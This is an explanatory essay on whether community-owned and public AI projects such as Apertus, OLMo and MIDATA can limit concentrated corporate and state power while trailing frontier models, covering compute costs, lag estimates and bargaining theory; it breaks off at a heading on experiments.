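# Whether community-owned AI can check concentrated power without reaching the frontier

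## What community-owned AI is and which kinds of power it might check

Community-owned AI is artificial intelligence (AI) controlled by members, users or a public body answerable to them, and not by investors. They may control a model, the data behind it or the computers it runs on. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, publish a language model called Apertus. Swiss patients own and govern MIDATA, a cooperative that holds their health data. The members of READ Coop look after Transkribus, a program that transcribes historical handwriting. AI models and services that public institutions provide or fund for general use are commonly called public AI.

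All of these projects are weaker or narrower than the richest companies' systems, and they may always be. Only a few firms and states have the computing capacity that the strongest models need, which gives them a large say over what AI costs, who gets it and on what terms. Power is concentrated when a few actors control prices, access or political outcomes. People disagree about whether community-owned AI can limit such control while trailing the leading systems.

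### Training, running and the frontier

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns one piece of text into another. Developers find these numbers through training, in which a program works through an enormous body of text, predicts each next fragment and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's 2026 model page *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Running a finished model is a separate process in which someone loads the weights onto a machine and sends it a request, which doesn't change the weights.

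Training and running a model both need compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips, but training needs far more. Slater and Masiello (2023), in *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from ‘Big Tech’?*, cited reports that OpenAI had spent over $4 million on training GPT-3 and over $100 million on GPT-4. BLOOM, a model that more than a thousand researchers built together, took 117 days on a French public supercomputer and a grant worth about €3 million. The Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind Apertus, started in December 2023 with over 10 million hours of chip time and 20 million Swiss francs. Answering one question costs very little by comparison, but a popular service answers so many that one estimate put the cost of running ChatGPT in 2023 at $700,000 a day. A town council that could never afford to train a model may therefore be able to run one that somebody else has trained.

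A community can run someone else's model itself only if the developer releases the weights. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, regardless of who made it. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and methods, so outsiders can study how it was made and, with enough compute, reproduce it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users send their requests to computers run by the developer or a partner.

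People who download the weights of someone else's trained model and build on them inherit the choices that went into its training, as Slater and Masiello point out. They can adjust the model afterwards but cannot cheaply undo those choices, whereas programmers can rewrite any line of ordinary open-source software.

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems at a given time, including unreleased ones. The lag is how long a trailing model takes to match a level of capability after the frontier reaches it. One specialist estimated in Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026) that the first Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it launched. Such comparisons cover only released models, so they understate the lag whenever a company has a stronger model in-house.

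### Ownership, openness and capability

Ownership concerns who makes the decisions, openness concerns what the owner publishes, and capability concerns how well the system performs. People often confuse the three. They treat a free download as a form of democratic control, or assume a public model has failed unless it matches the best commercial one. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, rejected that last standard when version 1.5 came out in July 2026. He said in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* that the aim was to provide trustworthy, transparent AI that organisations can build on, not to compete with private companies' frontier models.

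In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) classifies collectively controlled projects in detail. He starts from political scientist Elinor Ostrom's finding that communities had managed irrigation systems, fisheries and forests for long periods under their own rules, without private owners or state command. He defines a commons-governed AI institution as one that pools at least one layer of the resources AI needs, and in which a defined community sets the rules for access, contribution and benefit. He distinguishes five layers: data, compute, models, energy, and "knowledge and evaluation", which includes performance tests, documentation and shared software.

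Garrido-Merchán then combines the layers with eight functions from Ostrom's work to form a grid of forty cells. A community has to draw boundaries around the resource and its membership, match what people take with what they put in, let those affected change the rules, and monitor use. It also needs graduated penalties, an inexpensive way to settle conflicts, legal recognition of its right to organise, and small bodies nested within larger ones. He places ten recurring types of institution on the grid, from the data trust to the public AI programme.

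His main claim about the grid is that institutions covering a single layer are fragile. A data cooperative without compute has to rent it, and an open-weight model may depend on data and machines that its users have no say over. He argues that the institutions that last combine several layers. He bases this on his own qualitative ratings on a four-point scale, and he calls the chart a map and not a measurement. He does not compare survival rates, so the claim is best read as a plausible hypothesis with examples.

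Garrido-Merchán's category is narrower than community-owned AI because it excludes arrangements run from the top down. He calls the National AI Research Resource, an American scheme that pools computing for researchers, a "quasi-commons" because administrators rather than users decide who is eligible and how much computing they get. Users of EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing body, don't make these decisions either. Community-owned AI includes such bodies as long as they answer to the people they serve. A drawback of this wider definition is that a government may own a model on its citizens' behalf and also be one of the powers whose control over access needs checking.

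Five examples show how ownership and openness come apart.

| Example | Who decides | Who may use it | Who can withdraw it | Community-owned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, a public model | ETH Zurich and EPFL, with equal votes | Anyone who accepts the licence and use policy and gives contact details | The institutes can end new releases; existing copies remain | Yes, through public bodies |
| OLMo, a nonprofit model | The board of the Allen Institute for AI, which depends on its funder | Anyone | The institute can end new releases; existing copies remain | No |
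| Qwen, a corporate open-weight model | Alibaba | Anyone, within Alibaba's terms | Alibaba can end new releases; existing copies remain | No |
| MIDATA, a data cooperative | Its members | Medical researchers, if members agree to share | Members, by declining to share | Yes |
| Alps, a supercomputer that works as a shared pool | The Swiss AI Initiative's steering committee, for the initiative's allocation | Applicants who win a grant | The committee, by not renewing a grant | Yes, through public bodies |

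Apertus only just qualifies as community-owned. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Organization* page lists six voting members on the steering committee, three from each institute, and the committee decides strategy and resource allocation. The national supercomputing centre has an observer. Hospitals, newsrooms and cantons that use the model have no seat, and they influence the committee through the Swiss state, which owns the two institutes.

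OLMo is at least as open but falls outside the definition. Its maker, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, released both the model and its whole development process with *Olmo 3* in November 2025, and was still releasing fully open work at the end of November 2026. But Ai2 is a nonprofit whose users do not elect its board. The board picks the chief executive, as GeekWire reported in March 2026 when Ali Farhadi left the post. A foundation of the Allen estate also has influence because it funds Ai2. The foundation turned towards applied uses of AI and began to require grant proposals, and GeekWire later named those changes among the reasons Farhadi and several leading researchers left.

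MIDATA is the reverse case, showing that a community can fully own something and have good reasons to keep it closed. Its members decide democratically whether medical researchers may use their data, and researchers they refuse get no access. Garrido-Merchán finds the same pattern in Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that a people as a whole should govern data about it.

The column on withdrawal matters most for questions of power. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are on thousands of private machines. Even Apertus's use policy does not bind later recipients. A contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum thread *Apertus* noted that anyone who receives an unmodified copy under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, has to comply only with that licence. Old copies do become outdated, and the Apertus team advises users to download new weights every six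 months, partly so that it can honour requests to delete personal data. By contrast, a small grant of compute on Alps lasts six months, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*, and after that the researcher needs another.

Member-owned projects that build their own models are rare. Andi (2026) reports in *The Other AI*, an essay for the Canadian technology cooperative Hypha, that Melissa Torres of READ Coop knew of no cooperatively governed AI initiative other than Transkribus, which started with a large European Commission grant. Much of the evidence about models behind the frontier therefore comes from corporate ones. If Qwen pushes down a competitor's price, that is evidence about open weights and only indirectly about community ownership.

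### Four tests

A project can check one kind of power and do nothing about another, so it helps to separate four tests.

A project passes the price test if dominant firms charge less, or give better service for the same money, than they would if the project did not exist. Falling prices alone do not show this, since the cost of AI also falls for other reasons. Economists call it a yardstick effect when a member-owned or public rival with a limited role causes such an improvement.

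A project passes the access test if it gives people a usable outside option when someone else controls a system they need. An outside option is what a party to a negotiation gets by breaking it off and going elsewhere. Whoever controls the system can deny access, cut it off without notice or attach conditions, and a government can order a company within its reach to do any of these. In a 2026 Stanford Social Innovation Review article, Trebor Scholz, a scholar of cooperatively owned platforms, and Mark Esposito point to the International Criminal Court, which depended on Microsoft's infrastructure while the Trump administration was threatening the court.

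A public service can have secure access to an AI model without controlling it. A hospital, for example, might have a dependable contract for a commercial model but no say in how the supplier changes it. The public-control test is whether courts, hospitals and similar services can use systems that a public body can inspect, adapt and keep running after a supplier leaves. The canton of Ticino, which translates sensitive documents in-house with Apertus, is a small working example.

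The last test is the seizure test. A project passes if it makes it harder for a small group, such as a company's leadership or a faction within a government, to use AI to take or keep political power, or to coerce others through force, surveillance or attacks on computer systems. Cheap and dependable AI for everyone else would not be enough if the group had far stronger AI.

How good a trailing model must be depends on the test. Slater and Masiello distinguish markets where the best model wins from markets where any model above some threshold will do and suppliers compete on other things, such as marketing. The public-control test is largely about thresholds. A migration office, for example, only needs its translations to be adequate. Those who worry most about seizure think what matters is how a model ranks against others.

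### The case for community ownership

Scholz and Esposito make the most sweeping proposal. They argue that a few companies control an "extraction stack" of hardware, cloud services, models, labour and applications, and that the people who depend on it have no democratic say. In their view, ethical guidelines cannot fix this because the incentives come from ownership, and regulating the dominant platforms is not enough either. They say cooperatives, public institutions and social movements should build a "solidarity stack" and take ownership of each layer, since "a democratic AI cannot simply rent space on the extraction stack".

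For the infrastructure layer, they want community-owned federated servers, and they cite Hostsharing, a German hosting cooperative, and the rural electric cooperatives that Americans founded in the 1930s. Their model for data is MIDATA. For labour, they describe a cooperative that African content moderators and data labellers formed in Kenya to see whether workers could develop and own local AI models. For knowledge, they want systems whose outputs people can understand and contest. To connect the layers, they recommend partnerships between local governments and cooperatives, open models such as Apertus, and federated learning, a method that trains a shared model while each participant's data stays where it is.

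Scholz and Esposito admit that the infrastructure projects are experimental and modest in scale. The International Cooperative Alliance represents a movement of about a billion members, but its job is advocacy, and it has no structure for operating shared computers. Scholz and Esposito's examples show that such organisations can exist, but the two do not measure how these organisations affect the large companies' prices or conduct.

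Andi argues for cooperative data centres on more local grounds, saying that profits would stay in the community and that members could give local businesses and schools priority in using the capacity. Slater and Masiello, technology-policy consultants, one of whom was Google's head of information policy, make the weaker claim that open alternatives help constrain powerful firms without necessarily making a market less concentrated. Firefox, for example, gave people another web browser and drove the market forward, but most people still used browsers from a few big companies.

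None of these writers sets the argument out in steps. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. A few companies control the strongest models and much of the infrastructure beneath them, and their power over users comes largely from users having nowhere else to go.
2. For many purposes a model has to be good enough, not the best, so a trailing model can be somewhere else to go.
3. Users can move to it at a bearable cost. They can get the weights, find compute to run them and adapt their other software.
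4. If members or an answerable public body make the controlling decisions at every layer the service needs, no dominant company can buy the alternative, switch it off or turn it against its users.
5. Companies and governments that know users can leave will charge less and impose fewer conditions. Where they do not, the users who leave still have a service under their own control.
6. Community-owned AI therefore limits concentrated power even while it trails the frontier.

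The fourth premise is the only one specific to ownership. Without it the argument supports Qwen as much as Apertus.

### The case against

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that many nominally open AI systems are effectively closed. As Garrido-Merchán reports their view, when a company releases a model's weights but keeps the training data secret and is the only one with the necessary compute, others get the model but not the capacity to produce or contest it. Presenting such a system as open is called openwashing. Their criticism is of false openness rather than community ownership, but it also applies to any project that controls one layer of an AI system and depends on others for the rest.

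Compute is the layer that community-owned AI is most likely to lack. Garrido-Merchán, following an analysis by Girish Sastry and colleagues, notes that outsiders can detect and count compute, that its owners can easily exclude others, and that very few firms make the chips. Even an exemplary data cooperative may depend on machines that a few actors control. He also points to free-riding, because copying a model or a software library costs almost nothing while maintaining it is expensive, and the companies with the most resources are best placed to profit from other people's maintenance.

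Two further objections go beyond his account. The first is that whoever reaches a capability first holds the decisive power. The second is that trailing projects spread capabilities without changing structural risk, which is harm that arises from incentives and the distribution of power rather than from a single accident or misuse. The full case against community-owned AI as a check on power has the following steps, though no single critic has to accept all of them.

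1. The gravest forms of power come from having the most capable system, or having it first. A rival who reaches the same level later gains much less.
2. Community-owned projects will go on trailing, because they cannot obtain compute on the scale of the frontier.
3. Even behind the frontier they rely on chips, cloud services and often trained models from the actors whose power they hope to limit, and those actors can cut them off or absorb their work.
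4. Whatever the projects publish is open to everyone, including people who would misuse it and dominant companies with the most resources to exploit it.
5. Spreading capabilities in this way changes neither the incentive to race for the frontier nor the distribution of power among those who reach it.
6. Trailing projects therefore leave concentrated power and structural risk roughly where they were, and may add to the danger of misuse.

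An advocate of community ownership can accept the first two premises and still expect cheaper contracts or a hospital system that stays under public control, because neither depends on being first. The third premise is harder to accept. The case for ownership depends most on people who leave a dominant supplier being able to run the alternative without its permission, and this premise implies that they can't.

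## How far community and open models trail the frontier

In early December 2026, the best downloadable AI model was about three months behind the best model available to the public. The downloadable model was made by a company, Moonshot, and nearly all published estimates of the lag are also for companies' models. The few models that public bodies and nonprofits train themselves are much further behind, probably by around two years at release.

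### Measuring lag

To measure lag, researchers need a common scale of capability, a release date for each model and a rule for deciding when two models are equally capable. They build the scale from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks such as science questions or programming problems. They then measure the time between an open-weight model's release and the date when a closed model first reached the same score.

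*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight models and the frontier with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo led the American open-weight models with 323 and was 177 days behind the frontier.

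The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The other 29 days passed after that release. The best open model's lag grows by a day every day, then drops when a better open model appears. Launch-day figures therefore make open models look closer to the frontier than they usually are. Raschka's other launch figures include 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo.

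### Estimates for companies' open-weight models

The research group Epoch AI averages the lag over longer periods, using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025 it estimated that the best open-weight models reached a given score an average of 3.5 months after the best models of any kind, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in scores at any one time was about 7 index points. The lag varied a great deal. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model for a time in 2024.

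In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 index points, so far that year. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The increase from its earlier estimate of three months is weak evidence that open models had fallen further behind, because that estimate had a wide uncertainty interval and used a different method.

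Epoch AI's test for whether an open model has caught up with the frontier is also lenient. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and counted the open model as caught up if it beat the frontier model in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the estimated lag rose from four months to six.

The lag also differs by skill. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, released in June. On narrow hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model from February 2026, but on longer exercises in simulated networks, it performed only about as well as one from November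 2025. AISI therefore estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in its earlier internal tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

### Public and private tests

A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks found that open models trailed closed ones by roughly four to six months on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions the testers keep to themselves. For each benchmark, the comparison set a series of scores and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each one. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed them 4.3 months later.

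The figure for public tests agrees well with Epoch AI's estimate of four months, or six under the stricter rule. The figure for private tests differs, most likely because developers can prepare for public tests by training a model on similar questions or adjusting it until its score rises. Neither method helps as much with questions they have never seen. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that open-weight developers do more of this, and warns that its own figure may therefore be too low. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, also judged open-weight models to be very far behind on a few unusual tests, although it called the leading Chinese models strong.

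Some of the extra lag may come from flaws in the testing. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up there can lower a model's score. Closed developers have also sometimes had an advantage on supposedly private tests, as when OpenAI had access to material from the mathematics test FrontierMath. Some private tests show a shorter lag. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on results from METR, an evaluation group with its own set of tasks. Eight to ten months is still the safer planning figure for work that resembles no well-known benchmark, because an organisation's own tasks are closer to an unseen test than to a published one.

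### Where Apertus and OLMo stand

All of these figures describe models whose makers publish the weights but withhold much else. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, and none came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Apertus and OLMo are released with their training data, and how far they trail the frontier needs a separate estimate. Only Apertus is community-owned, but OLMo is useful evidence of what a developer can achieve without a large company's resources.

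Apertus 70B Instruct and Olmo 3.1 32B Think are difficult to compare directly with today's leading models. Artificial Analysis lists no score for either on its current index because neither has a public API through which outsiders can test it. Two other sites reprint scores from older versions of the index, which give some idea of the gap. CloudPrice's *Apertus 70B Instruct* lists 7.7 points for Apertus, in 223rd place, and LLMBase's *Olmo 3.1 32B Think* lists 13.9 for Olmo. GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 of the index with 51, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. The scores may come from different versions, so the ratios mean little, but differences in scoring are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

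Scores on a single test, GPQA, are easier to interpret. It consists of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, so guessing gets about 25% right. The same two sites report scores of about 30% for Apertus and 59% for Olmo. Much of that difference arises because Olmo 3.1 Think works through a problem in writing before it answers, whereas the first Apertus answered directly.

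Neither model has a published lag, but one can be estimated from the Epoch AI score of a model with similar ability. The Verge Today, citing Swissinfo, described Apertus at launch as comparable to Meta's Llama 3 from 2024. Epoch AI gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 a score of just under 126, about the same as GPT-4 had in March 2023. Apertus came out in September 2025, so by this estimate it was about 30 months behind at launch. The specialist Swissinfo consulted said two years, so a range of two to two and a half years seems reasonable.

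Olmo 3.1 Think, which Ai2 released in December 2025, was probably at least 15 months behind OpenAI at launch. The best available comparison is with Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, which VentureBeat reported that Olmo beat on a mathematics competition. Epoch AI gave a much larger Qwen 3 model 135.5 points, a level that OpenAI had reached in September 2024. Olmo would have been 15 months behind if it were as good as that larger model, but it is probably weaker, since the comparison was with a smaller one.

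Small developers also release major models less often, so their average lag is longer than their lag at launch. Ai2 followed Olmo 3.1 with Olmo Hybrid, a model of only 7 billion parameters, in March 2026, and its announcements from August to November include no larger successor. By December 2026, Olmo 3.1 was at least 27 months behind by the same measure. When Ai2 launched Olmo 3, its researchers wrote that fully open models have to be competitive to remain viable, and can't merely replicate what others released 6 to 12 months before.

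The Swiss team updated Apertus in July 2026. Version 1.5 added images and audio and improved reasoning and the use of software tools. Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, said in the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre's announcement (CSCS, 2026) that it was not an entirely new model. To keep its lag at two years, version 1.5 had to match the best closed models of July 2024, but the announcement gave no benchmark figures. Ibrahim (2026) reported in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that the model was closing the gap with its rivals but was still weak on key tasks.

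### How much of the lag comes from compute

Part of the case against community ownership is that community projects will keep trailing the frontier because they cannot get enough compute. Figures for models from 2025 and early 2026 only partly support this. The table gives the total number of arithmetic operations used to train each model, in units of 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion).

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute |
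|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B, fully open | Ai2, a nonprofit | December 2025 | about 1.2 |
| Apertus 70B, fully open | ETH Zurich and EPFL | September 2025 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2.5, open-weight | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5, closed | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 |
| Grok 4, closed | xAI | July 2025 | 500 |

The Apertus team reports its figure in *Apertus*. Epoch AI estimated the last three figures and labels those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. The Olmo figure is based on the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Olmo has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 6.1 trillion tokens, which gives 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. For Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the same rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴, close to the team's figure.

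Training Apertus took slightly more compute than training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. Olmo beat Apertus on the science questions with about a sixth of the compute. So a shortage of compute for the final training run can't explain why Apertus is so far behind companies' open-weight models. Those companies have more staff and can run more experiments. Moonshot also uses a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a small part of the model for each token, so the same compute can train a much larger model. Ai2 released its own training software for such designs in October 2026.

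Developers' priorities also affect the measured gap. The Swiss team trained Apertus on more than 1,800 languages and designed it to comply with European copyright rules. Tests of science and programming in English don't measure language coverage or copyright compliance.

Both projects trail the frontier in compute. GPT-5 took roughly ten times as much compute as Apertus, and Grok 4 roughly 75 times as much. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months and that 72% of the world's total since 2022 had gone to the United States. A public supercomputer of fixed size therefore makes up a smaller share of the world's total every quarter.

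Many governments could afford to train a model at the scale of Apertus or Olmo. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, estimates that training Olmo 3.1 cost about $2.75 million for 1.376 million hours of chip time, which implies a price of $2 an hour. That covers the 56 days on 1,024 chips that Ai2 reported for the original Olmo 3. Adding the further 21 days on 224 chips used to produce version 3.1 would bring the total to about $3 million. At the same hourly price, the six million hours for Apertus would cost about $12 million. These sums leave out salaries, data and failed experiments.

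Ai2 has since secured far more funding. The US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA awarded it $152 million in 2025, and new machines began to come online in May 2026, according to Ai2 (2026). These resources could shorten its next large model's lag behind the frontier, but they also make one of the most open AI developers partly dependent on NVIDIA, the leading supplier of AI chips.

### Unreleased models

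All of these lags are counted from the day a developer released or announced its closed model. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a rival that catches up three months after the release is six months behind the company. Epoch AI and Raschka both point out that leading companies may have stronger models that they haven't released.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend computer systems, so an index of models available to everyone would have missed it. Epoch AI found that the model was around seven months ahead of the trend on cyber tests. Anthropic's own researchers reported that GLM-5.3 offered the same general kind of ability about five months after Mythos Preview was announced (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*), but nobody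 outside Anthropic can easily tell what the company was using internally by then.

The lag between publicly released models is still roughly the right measure for the price test, because customers compare the products they can buy. The lag that matters for the seizure test is at least that long and may be longer, because a small group could use its best system without releasing it.

### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

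How much better the leading model is depends on both the lag in months and the speed of progress. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every *d* months, and a trailing model repeats the leader's path *L* months later. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). With a four-month lag, that factor is 2 if capability doubles every four months and 4 if it doubles every two months. If progress speeds up in this way, the leader's advantage grows even though a chart of the lag stays flat.

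Lyptus Research measured hacking ability by the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. The Decoder reported that this length had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models were about 5.7 months behind. At the newer pace, that lag means closed models can complete tasks about twice as long as open models can. At the older pace, the tasks would be about 1.5 times as long. Mozilla did the same calculation for METR's tasks, most of which involve software, and got a factor of 1.74 from a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months.

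The gap in task length grows quickly with the lag. At Mozilla's doubling time, a model two years behind would be limited to tasks about a twentieth as long as the leader's. This is an illustration, not a measurement of Apertus or OLMo, because nobody knows whether progress was that regular over two years. It does show why a 24-month community lag is much more than six times as bad as a four-month corporate lag.

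Even when the ratio between the leader's and the follower's task lengths stays the same, the absolute difference grows as both improve. If the leader can handle 12-hour tasks and the follower 6-hour ones, they are 6 hours apart. After both double, they are 12 hours apart. The wider gap matters only to users for whom the extra hours open up new kinds of work.

The frontier appears to have sped up during 2026. On Epoch AI's index, the leading score rose about 9 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. It then rose about 15 points, to 174, in the less than seven months before Bogaart and colleagues reported Claude Fable 5.2's record. These figures are approximate because Epoch AI recalculates older scores as it adds tests. Still, a month of lag in late 2026 meant a gap of about twice as many points as a month of lag a year earlier.

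Mozilla, by contrast, found that open models are improving faster than closed ones on METR's tasks, with a doubling time of 3.9 months against 5.5. If both trends continued, open models would catch up within a year. However, trends fitted to a handful of releases rarely last that long, and the other evidence does not show the gap closing.

### Borrowed weights

A community can avoid most of the two-year lag by adapting a company's model instead of training its own. SEA-LION, a publicly funded family of models for South-East Asian languages, works this way. *Buy versus Build an LLM* records that the developers took a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and trained it further on 200 billion tokens, using about 76,000 hours of chip time. Training Apertus took about 80 times as many hours. A smaller SEA-LION model, which the developers built on Google's Gemma, took 1,350 hours.

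A project that adapts a company's open-weight model trails the frontier by the company's lag plus the time the adaptation takes. It can therefore be less than a year behind, while Apertus is at least two years behind. But it depends on the company continuing to publish weights, and several companies changed their policies on this in 2026.

Meta had been the best-known American supporter of open weights, and it published those of Llama 4 in April 2025. A year later, it offered its new model, Muse Spark, only through its own servers, according to Epoch AI's list of models. Alibaba had also published many of its Qwen models, but in spring 2026 it kept Qwen 3.6 Plus on its own servers and released a smaller model with 27 billion parameters for download. Google similarly published the weights of Gemma 4 in April 2026 but withheld those of its stronger Gemini models.

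Other companies moved towards openness. Epoch AI classed Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, as restricted in use, but classed the 2026 models Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 as unrestricted. In the summer of 2026, a major American lab returned to open weights, according to Mozilla, and the US government considered banning them but decided against it. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December.

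A single company's withdrawal does little harm as long as others continue. At $2 an hour, the chip time for adapting the 70-billion-parameter Llama would cost about $150,000, so a public project can afford to start again from a different model. The greater danger is that the leading developers all stop at about the same time, because their investors want a return or governments intervene. Existing copies would keep working but fall a month further behind every month. A community that was four months behind would be sixteen months behind after a year, roughly where Olmo 3.1 was at launch on the most favourable estimate.

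## When an inferior alternative improves a bargain

A model that trails the frontier might help even the people who never use it. If a hospital can switch to such a model, the seller of a frontier model may cut its price to keep the hospital as a customer. Armilla's *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*, a commentary by a company that sells AI-related services, makes this argument for open-weight models, which it says don't have to beat the frontier companies as long as they give buyers "a credible right to exit". *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) likewise expects more competition if users can credibly threaten to leave, and favours capable open models because small companies could use them to build AI agents that work for users. Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir present public AI in *Policy 101* as a counterbalance to corporate concentration.

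Sellers have little reason to fear losing a customer who would be worse off leaving. Economists have found that the effect of an inferior alternative on a bargain depends heavily on when and how the buyer can use it.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Suppose a hospital group values a year's use of a frontier model at 100 units of money, and the seller can supply it at no cost. Any price between 0 and 100 leaves both sides better off than no deal, but the hospital group wants a lower price and the seller wants a higher one.

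In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict the outcome of a bargain. He started from five conditions, which Navarro and Veszteg (2020) set out in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*. The two sides choose a deal that can't be improved for one without hurting the other, and neither accepts less than it would get without an agreement. If their positions are identical, they get the same. Measuring one side's payoff in different units doesn't change the agreement, and neither does removing deals they wouldn't have chosen anyway.

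The only rule that meets all five conditions is that the parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over their disagreement payoffs, which each receives while the negotiation remains unsettled. If a deal creates total value *V*, and the disagreement payoffs are *b* for the buyer and *s* for the seller, the amount left to share is *V* − *b* − *s*. The product is largest when they split that amount equally, so the buyer gets *b* + (*V* − *b* − *s*)/2.

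With no alternative, the hospital and the seller each have a disagreement payoff of 0. The hospital pays 50 for something worth 100, so it gains 50.

Now suppose the hospital can run a free community model worth 40 while the talks continue. A deal then adds only 60 to what the hospital already has. The hospital gets 40 + (100 − 40)/2 = 70, and the price falls from 50 to 30. The community model saves the hospital 20, even though it is worth less than half as much as the frontier model and the hospital stops using it once the deal is signed. Each further unit of value in the community model would save the hospital another half unit.

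The hospital saves money because the seller is in more of a hurry to agree. While the talks continue, the seller earns nothing from the hospital, whereas the hospital loses only the difference in value between the two models. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) gives the example of the British Coal Board, which built up a year's stock of coal under Margaret Thatcher before a confrontation with the miners' union. The stock could not replace the miners for ever, but it made a long dispute much less costly for the Board.

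### When using the alternative means leaving

The result changes if the hospital must end talks permanently before it can use the community model. For example, it may not have the staff to run two systems, or the seller may refuse to deal with it again. The community model is still worth 40, but it is now only an outside option.

The hospital could threaten to leave unless it gets 70, but the seller knows the threat is not credible because the hospital would get 40 by leaving and 50 by staying. The hospital therefore gets 50, the same as it would if the community model did not exist.

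Under the outside option principle, an alternative that requires leaving the negotiation matters only if it is better than the deal the party would otherwise get. Muthoo explains this with the sale of a house. The owner would accept £50,000, the buyer would pay up to £70,000, and they would normally settle on £60,000. A fixed offer of £59,000 from someone else doesn't raise the price, because the owner would rather sell at £60,000. An offer above £60,000 does raise it, but the buyer only has to match that offer.

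Under the principle, the hospital's payoff is the larger of half the frontier model's value and the full value of the community model. The table shows this payoff in three cases.

| Value of frontier model | Value of community model | No alternative | Can use it during talks | Must leave to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| 100 | 60 | 50 | 80 | 60 |
| 200 | 60 | 100 | 130 | 100 |

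When the frontier model is worth 100, a community model worth 60 is a useful exit for the hospital because 60 is more than the 50 it would get from an even split. If the frontier model is worth 200 by the time the community model is built, an even split gives the hospital 100, so the option of leaving for a model worth 60 makes no difference. Using the community model during talks would still raise the hospital's payoff from 100 to 130.

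An exit therefore has to be worth more than half as much as the frontier model, at least when the two sides would otherwise split the value equally. If a model's value were proportional to the length of the tasks it can complete, the alternative would have to trail the frontier by less time than the frontier takes to double that length. By Mozilla's figures for software tasks, the best corporate open-weight models would narrowly meet this condition, while a model two years behind would fall far short. However, few users value models in strict proportion to task length. For translating routine letters, an old model may be worth nearly as much as a new one, which would make it a strong exit.

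A weak exit can also matter if talks might collapse for reasons outside either side's control. Muthoo's example is a rise in the housing market that ends the gains from a sale during the haggling. The price then depends partly on what each side would receive after a collapse, much as it does on a disagreement payoff. A hospital that fears its supplier might suddenly have to cut it off, perhaps by government order, therefore has some use for a community model worth 40. If the risk of collapse were the only pressure to agree, and both sides were equally averse to it, the hospital would again get 70.

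### What happens in experiments

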